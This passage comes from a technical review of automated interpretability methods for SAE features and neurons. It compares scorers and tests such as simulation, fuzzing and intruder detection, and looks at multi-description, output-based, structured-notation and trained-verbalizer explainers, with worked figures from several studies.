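Ordinary passages cut at random points make it easier to see whether a scorer uses the explanation, because the position of the peak is no longer a clue. Half of Chen's passages still came from places where the feature was active, but the best rule based on a single position shared by all 49 features scored only 0.015. Explanations clearly helped Jev find the active tokens. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when each feature had another feature's explanation. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences between tokens in the same text, and 0.045 came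 from differences between texts.

### The same explanation with a different scorer

Chen's results also show how much a score depends on who uses the explanation to make predictions. In the next table, every predictor that used explanations received the same ones, which GPT-4 wrote for the same 400 neurons.

| Predictor | Uses the explanation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True average activation of each text | No | 0.288 |
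| First five texts in the file | No | 0.227 |
| Jev | Yes | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, as published in 2023 | Yes | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.125 |
| Laya, multilingual version | Yes | 0.012 |
| Laya, typed-decision version | Yes | 0.000 |

The two versions of Laya, an open model of the same general type as Jev, did no better with the right explanation than with the wrong one. If a study had used either as its scorer, all 400 neurons would have seemed impossible to explain. Llama is a more realistic example. On the 49 SAE features and ordinary passages, its correlation was 0.194 with the right explanations, compared with Jev's 0.331. With the wrong explanations, Llama's correlation was only 0.019. Llama could therefore use the explanations, but its correlation was two fifths lower than Jev's.

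Most of Jev's advantage over GPT-4 in the table came from distinguishing texts rather than tokens. TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev, does not disclose its training data, which might have included OpenAI's published neurons. Chen computed the activations on the ordinary passages for the study, so those results are less likely to reflect memorization. The study has one author, and nobody else can inspect the scorer behind its best results. Llama's results are easier to check, and they support the conclusion that explanations improve predictions on ordinary passages.

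Errors in computing the activations can affect a score even more than the choice of scorer. Many language models are meant to receive a special token at the start of every text, and the SAE for GPT-2 small had been trained with it. The median correlation between the recomputed activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.978 with the token and only 0.082 when Chen left it out. The first ordinary token then took its place and produced extreme internal values, so a median of 84% of the SAE's activity fell on that one token. Even an excellent description would have scored badly because the activations it was scored against were wrong.

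Once Chen had fixed the descriptions and measured activations correctly, the ranking of features was far more stable than in the experiments with random draws. When the texts for the 49 features were split in half, agreement between the halves implied reliabilities of roughly 0.9. Jev predicted a value for every token, and the feature was inactive in some of the texts. These two facts may explain much of the difference from the near-zero ICC for simulation. Simulation is therefore not always unreliable, and its reliability has to be measured for each test.

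Scores that can rank features may still be too noisy to rank descriptions of the same feature. Neuronpedia had 105 descriptions of the 49 features, at least two for each. Jev's scores were highest for the same description on the stored texts and on ordinary passages for 36 of the 49 features, compared with about half by chance. But the best description also differed between two halves of the same set of texts 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as it differed between the two sets. Ten passages per feature were therefore too few to show whether the choice of texts changed which description scored best. Comparisons between single-shot and interactive explainers have the same problem when the differences are small, because they also rank descriptions of one feature.

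### Features of random networks

A low score may be less convincing evidence of a problem with a feature because features that aren't meaningful can also score well. Chen cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026), in which SAEs trained on random transformers also received good scores. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so its features can't correspond to concepts that training produced.

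One reason may be that a random network still represents different tokens by different lists of numbers. From these lists, an SAE could learn a feature for the word "table", and "the word 'table'" would be an accurate description that scores well, even though the network would be computing nothing of interest with that feature. In a trained network, a feature that depends on the meaning of a whole passage might be much more important to the model but score much lower.

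Features of random networks can score well even though they have no learned function, so whether a feature is easy to describe is a separate question from whether the model has learned it. This makes a high score weaker evidence that a feature is meaningful, and it also makes a low score weaker evidence that a feature is an artifact of the SAE.

### Judging features from examples alone

If descriptions and scorers both introduce errors, researchers can test features without descriptions. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if nobody can put the pattern into words. The published version of their intruder detection study covers 105 features, up from 56 in an earlier version, and human accuracy is nearly the same, at 64%.

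This makes it possible to compare conventional scores with people's ability to see a pattern. The next table shows how strongly each test correlates with people's accuracy at finding the intruder.

| Test | Needs a description | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

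A correlation of 0.48 means that detection scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in human accuracy (0.48² = 0.23). If a feature's detection score is two standard deviations below average, we would expect its human accuracy to be only about one standard deviation below average. Many features with poor detection scores must therefore have patterns that people can see fairly well.

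Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human results, since people saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature. But fuzzing scores agreed much better with the same human results, so noise can't be the only reason for detection's low correlation. Fuzzing may have an advantage because its format is similar to the human test's. Both tests mark the active tokens in activating texts and random tokens in the others, so a text can look out of place just because the marked tokens do. Fuzzing's agreement with human judgment therefore doesn't fully resolve Chen's objection to it.

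The features mostly seemed less interpretable when language models judged them than when people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.83, but Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. As in Chen's experiments, a weak judge makes nearly every feature look hard to explain. The human judges were two researchers, and people with less experience of SAE features might have found fewer patterns. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two judges' accuracies had a correlation of 0.87, though each judge saw only three to five sets of texts per feature.

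Example embedding is the cheapest of these tests and needs neither a description nor a large language model. It adapts the embedding test by checking whether an activating text q is closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones:

Δ = average similarity of q to activating texts − average similarity of q to non-activating texts

The test repeats this with the roles reversed for a non-activating text, and the AUC summarizes how well the differences separate activating from non-activating texts. If a feature has a clear pattern, its activating texts should resemble one another, even if nobody has described what they share.

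The ordinary version of the embedding model had a correlation of only 0.42 with human accuracy, apparently because it didn't process the marks around active tokens correctly. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained it further on about 300 features from another model, which raised the correlation to 0.78. They chose only features that already scored above 0.7 in both fuzzing and detection, so the embedding model was trained on patterns that language models could already describe. It may therefore be least reliable on patterns that language models can't describe.

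## Whether the limit lies in the single sentence

People can see a pattern in many features whose descriptions score badly, so the form of the description may be part of the problem. Most explainers write one sentence about the texts that activate a feature. Researchers have also tried writing several sentences, describing what the feature promotes, describing groups of features, using a structured notation instead of English, and training a model to read a feature's direction. These changes could help with different kinds of features that are hard to describe, but few of the studies test hard features in particular.

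### Several descriptions for one unit

Polysemantic units are the obvious candidates for explanations of more than one sentence. *NeuronScope* describes neurons, not SAE features, in three stages. First, GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible cue. It then splits these into sentences that each state one condition, and a clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings. Finally, the system takes the most typical sentence from each group and revises it for up to five rounds. Each round produces eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

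The researchers tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4b | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision doesn't change the number of descriptions, so these gains don't show whether several descriptions are better than one. The researchers print some single descriptions from an earlier method next to their own, but don't score them. Some of the gain may also come from selection. The system tries up to 40 candidates for each description, and the researchers may have used the same held-out texts to choose among them and to report the result. Each description only has to predict activity on the texts that belong to its own meaning, so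 a high score doesn't mean the whole set predicts the neuron's activity.

One printed example suggests that splitting can make a description worse. The earlier method described a Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities and listed eight, including Corvallis, Auburn, Stillwater and Orono. All eight have a university, so "American college towns" might have been enough. *NeuronScope* instead gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions or events, and any populated place in the world. The third covers the other two, so these are not three separate meanings. For another neuron, one of the initial explanations concerned calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions it.

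In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) compared giving a unit several descriptions with giving it one. Their method, PRISM, collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by content, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. To score a description, the researchers generated texts that fit it and used AUC to measure how well the unit's activations separated those texts from ordinary ones. As a control, they scored descriptions PRISM had written for other neurons.

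| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five descriptions of the wrong neurons did as well as OpenAI's single descriptions of the right ones, which scored 0.64. PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.20 higher than the best wrong ones, so they contain information about the neurons. But PRISM's average description was hardly better than OpenAI's. A fair comparison would set PRISM's best of five against the best of five from OpenAI's method.

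For SAE features, even the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.54 in Gemma, close to chance. Kopf and colleagues treat this as further reason to doubt that SAEs make models easier to interpret. But PRISM's method may be partly responsible for the low scores, because it selects texts by their average activation over up to 512 tokens. This suits a unit that is active throughout a text better than a feature that responds to one word.

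### When another description is worth its length

With enough descriptions, one can fit any feature. A list with one entry for each activating text in a sample would be perfectly accurate and explain nothing. The example about names of fruit dealt with this by charging a price for each word, but left the price open. Information theory offers a way to set it. A description is worth adding if it shortens the record of where the feature is active by more than its own length. In bits, the total length is

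total = B × number of descriptions + n₁H(a₁/n₁) + n₀H(a₀/n₀)

Here B is the length of one description, n₁ is the number of texts that fit at least one description, and a₁ is how many of those activate the feature. The numbers n₀ and a₀ are the same counts for the remaining texts. The function H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) gives the average number of bits per text needed to record whether each text activates the feature, when a share p of them do.

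Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts activate a feature, and that the feature responds to two unrelated patterns, each accounting for 50 of those texts. Suppose also that a ten-word description takes 100 bits.

| Descriptions | Active texts found | False alarms | Bits for descriptions | Bits for the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 808 | 808 |
| One of the two patterns | 50 | 50 | 100 | 553 | 653 |
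| Both patterns | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Five unrelated to the feature | 5 | 495 | 500 | 808 | 1,308 |
| One for each active text | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Both real patterns are worth describing, even though the feature is inactive on half of the texts that fit them. The five unrelated descriptions take 500 bits and save nothing, because the feature is no more likely to be active on texts that fit them than on any others. An entry for a single text takes 100 bits and saves only about 8. The exact length of a description in bits depends on how one encodes the words. A larger sample justifies more descriptions, because the savings grow with the sample while the length of each description stays the same.

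Neither *NeuronScope* nor PRISM penalizes explanations for length. PRISM always writes five descriptions, even for a feature where nearly all of them mention units of time. A length penalty would remove most of those descriptions.

Several descriptions should therefore explain a hard feature better than one if the feature responds to a few patterns that are each easy to describe. PRISM's results make this plausible for some neurons, but not yet for SAE features. The approach won't help with a diffuse feature or one with arbitrary exceptions, because each added description would cover too few texts to be worth including.

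### Describing a feature by its effect

Some features, like the one that promotes gendered pronouns, are easier to describe by their effect than by their inputs. In the SPAR study, 7 of the 50 Delphi explanations failed because they described the wrong one of the two. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to describe effects.

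The cheaper method, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It converts the feature's direction v into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its final internal state into token scores, after a rescaling step called LayerNorm. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores in w and suppresses those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts with the feature fixed at a high activation and measures how much each token's score changes on average. This takes more computation, but it captures effects that pass through later layers.

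The researchers tested descriptions of 9,600 SAE features and 2,560 neurons in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passes if the first five activate it more on average. In the output test, the model writes text with the feature amplified, and separately with each of two random features amplified. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets of text matches the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

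Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15% to 30%. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually worked best. For Gemma 2, the combination improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The main exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where the best method was to generate several descriptions from activating texts and keep the one with the best simulation score.

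Some features make sense only when we know both what activates them and what they promote. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

A description by effect scores well on detection only if the promoted word also tends to appear in the activating texts. Suppose the description is "promotes the word 'war'" and the word appears in 60% of activating texts and 1% of the others. A scorer that looks for the word has a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.80. If the feature makes the word only slightly more likely, so that it appears in 5% of activating texts, balanced accuracy falls to 0.52, even though the description is just as correct.

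Output-based description helps explain some hard features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied it to "dead" features, for which nobody had found an activating text, leaving a single-shot explainer with nothing to work from. They used the tokens these features promote to find inputs that activated some of them in Gemma 2. The method is less useful when a feature's effect is as mixed as its inputs.

### Choosing the evidence by type

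A small embedding model could also identify a feature's type before the explainer reads any examples in detail. It compares the feature's active tokens with one another, then does the same for the tokens that follow them, the tokens the feature promotes, and passages of several lengths around the active token. It then passes the explainer only the kind of evidence whose examples are most alike, adjusting for how much they resemble examples from other features.

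Suppose a feature activates on the slash in "coffee/tea" but on no other slash. An explanation based mainly on the active token might be "slashes" or "or". Slashes are common among the active tokens of other features, so the adjustment should favor a short passage that includes both drinks. The sorting can also go wrong, for example when a feature activates on the "O" in "big O notation". The embedding model may rate the single letters as most similar, and the explainer would then never receive the words that reveal the subject.

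Sorting mainly prevents mistakes on features that already have a short description. It can also help with a feature whose effect is simple by directing the explainer to the tokens the feature promotes, but that gain comes from describing the effect. When no kind of evidence is coherent, sorting can only identify the feature as hard to explain. Excluding these features from the evaluation would raise the average score without explaining any of them.

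### Groups of features

Absorption is a reason to describe some features together. Suppose the "s" feature activates on every word that starts with "s" except "short", which a separate "short" feature has absorbed. If each feature has an activation of 1 when active, their sum is 1 for every word that starts with "s" and 0 for all others. "Starts with s" describes the sum exactly, although it is wrong about each feature separately.

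Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, grouped features to study how a language model's behavior changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and looked for SAE features that became more or less active on the transcripts as training went on. A language model described each feature and rated how interesting it was. The researchers discarded features that scored below 3 out of 5 and had a language model group the rest by similarity. One group combined four features related to a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

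To test whether the groups were useful, the researchers gave three language models pairs of 250-token samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The models answered with and without a hypothesis such as "the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona". The researchers counted a hypothesis as successful if it produced a statistically significant improvement. Of the hypotheses from groups, 26 of 29 succeeded (90%), compared with 9 of 20 from single features (45%).

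Grouping may not have caused the whole difference, because only the grouped features had to pass the filter for interest. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from the same autoencoder and found that 155 had no coherent pattern in their strongest examples. Yan and colleagues' single features had to correlate with training, so they were not a random sample, but a filter for interest could still make a large difference. Their results for single features are also hard to check. Their main table gives details of three single-feature hypotheses, none with a p-value below the threshold of 0.05.

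The hypotheses helped people less reliably than they helped language models. In a study with 32 volunteers, a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, and one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 28 points, although it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the volunteers' figures are imprecise.

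The experiment also didn't test whether a group's description predicts when its features are active. The researchers took one sample in each pair from a place where the feature or group was active, and the judges had to identify the training stage. A group can therefore be useful for tracking a change in behavior even if its members remain hard to explain.

The method groups features by their descriptions, so a feature with a bad description will end up in the wrong group or in none. Grouping features that are active on related texts might recover concepts that absorption has split among several features. Each group would then explain its members' combined activity, but predicting the activity of one member would still require a list of its exceptions.

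### A structured notation

English may also be too vague to state a simple pattern exactly. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for describing features, with three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "color" and "coloring", and a field matches a category, such as colors. An explainer can join elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or limit it to a context. For example, the pattern `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches "expected to" and "expects to".

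GPT-4o mini wrote and scored descriptions in this language and in English for 100 features per layer from three SAEs. The structured descriptions performed about as well as the English ones overall. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two English methods. They were also more consistent, as the explainer wrote identical patterns from different random examples of the same feature 33.6% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 12.2% for the English methods.

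The shorter patterns sometimes helped people too. Twenty-four AI experts each tried to write phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that would not. On 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with the patterns as with the English descriptions. For the "expected to" feature, the English description added that the phrase signals anticipation. This led one participant to offer, as a near miss, a sentence that mentioned the phrase itself, and the feature responded strongly to it. But for a feature that activates on days of the week within full sentences, the pattern for "days of the week" was too brief, and many participants wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature weakly.

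These 12 features already had accurate descriptions in both forms, so the study measures how clearly people understand descriptions of easy features. On harder features, semantic regexes have the same difficulty as English. Features in later layers need longer patterns, and Boggust and colleagues write that semantic regexes are "not a solution to polysemanticity". The pattern for one badly mixed feature was a string of alternatives including "by", "last", "then" and an arrow. Semantic regexes also have no operator for exceptions, so an explainer would have to write "except 'short'" as free text inside one of the elements.

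A structured notation therefore improves the description of features that follow a simple rule, but it hasn't been shown to help with hard ones. It also makes length easier to count. Researchers could penalize each element of a pattern, which would show when a feature needs a long list of alternatives.

### Models trained to read a direction

All the explainers so far rely on examples or on lists of tokens. A trained verbalizer instead receives the feature's direction as a change in its own internal state and learns to put it into words. In Meng and colleagues' version, a Gemma model reads a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:", and the researchers add the feature's direction v at the last few tokens:

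h′ = h + α n̄ v / ‖v‖

Here h is the internal state at one token, n̄ is the average length of the states at those tokens, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The researchers then train the layers after this point to produce the feature's Neuronpedia description. Nothing else in the input depends on the feature, so the model can only get the description from the direction.

The best version was trained on 48,000 features and tested on others. A language model judged whether each description agreed with Neuronpedia's. Agreement was 52.3% on 1,000 features that met the quality standard for training and 56.1% on 1,000 that met a stricter one. It reached 80.5% on 200 features from the part of the autoencoder that training prioritizes. The untrained model scored between 1.2% and 2.5% on the same three sets, so the verbalizer had clearly learned to interpret directions. Without further training,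 it also described features from another autoencoder for the same layer.

Agreement is a lenient test, however, because the judge accepts a description that is broader or narrower than the reference. For example, "the word 'stop'" would count as agreeing with "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". The test also measures agreement with another explainer, not with the feature's activity.

The test features had to have coherent examples and a good description already. In the sample of 200 random features, only 45 had a coherent pattern, and Neuronpedia's description was accurate for only 23 of those. This filter removes most of the features that one would want a verbalizer to describe. The excluded features' examples may look unrelated because the features have no simple meaning, or because their meaning lies in their effect. A description read from the feature's direction could help only in the second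 case.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a similar explainer model to improve on Neuronpedia's descriptions. The explainer first learned from those descriptions, then wrote several for each new feature. Another language model wrote texts to fit each description, and the researchers ran these texts through the model under study. They scored each description by the feature's strongest activation on any of its texts, trained the explainer to prefer higher-scoring descriptions, and repeated the process once.

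They compared it with Neuronpedia's method on unseen features, using generative accuracy and the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The table gives averages over two layers in each of three models.

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 27.4% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
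| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% | 67.1% |

The trained explainer, SAEExplainer, did best on all three averages, and much better than the GPT-4o mini descriptions it started from. But replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude in Neuronpedia's method raised generative accuracy by nearly 16 points, and SAEExplainer added fewer than 6 more. An ordinary explainer writing from examples therefore achieved most of that gain, which suggests that many of the poor descriptions were due to a weak explainer.

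The reward also favors long lists of possible triggers, because only the strongest activation counts. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". SAEExplainer's description named the Dart programming language, one of its libraries, a particular file, a class and two programming concepts. A sentence that included nearly all of these activated the feature strongly, while a sentence written from Neuronpedia's description did not activate it. SAEExplainer's description is clearly more useful, but this test doesn't show which of the named items matter. A length penalty in the reward would favor descriptions that name only those items.

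The evidence so far that trained verbalizers work comes mainly from features with good reference descriptions or from averages over unseen features. To test directly whether they can explain hard features, researchers could use features like the 155 without a coherent pattern. They could have a verbalizer describe each one, write texts from the description, and check whether those texts activate the feature more often than texts written from another feature's description. They would also need to amplify the feature, since some descriptions might correctly state its effect but not help predict when it activates.
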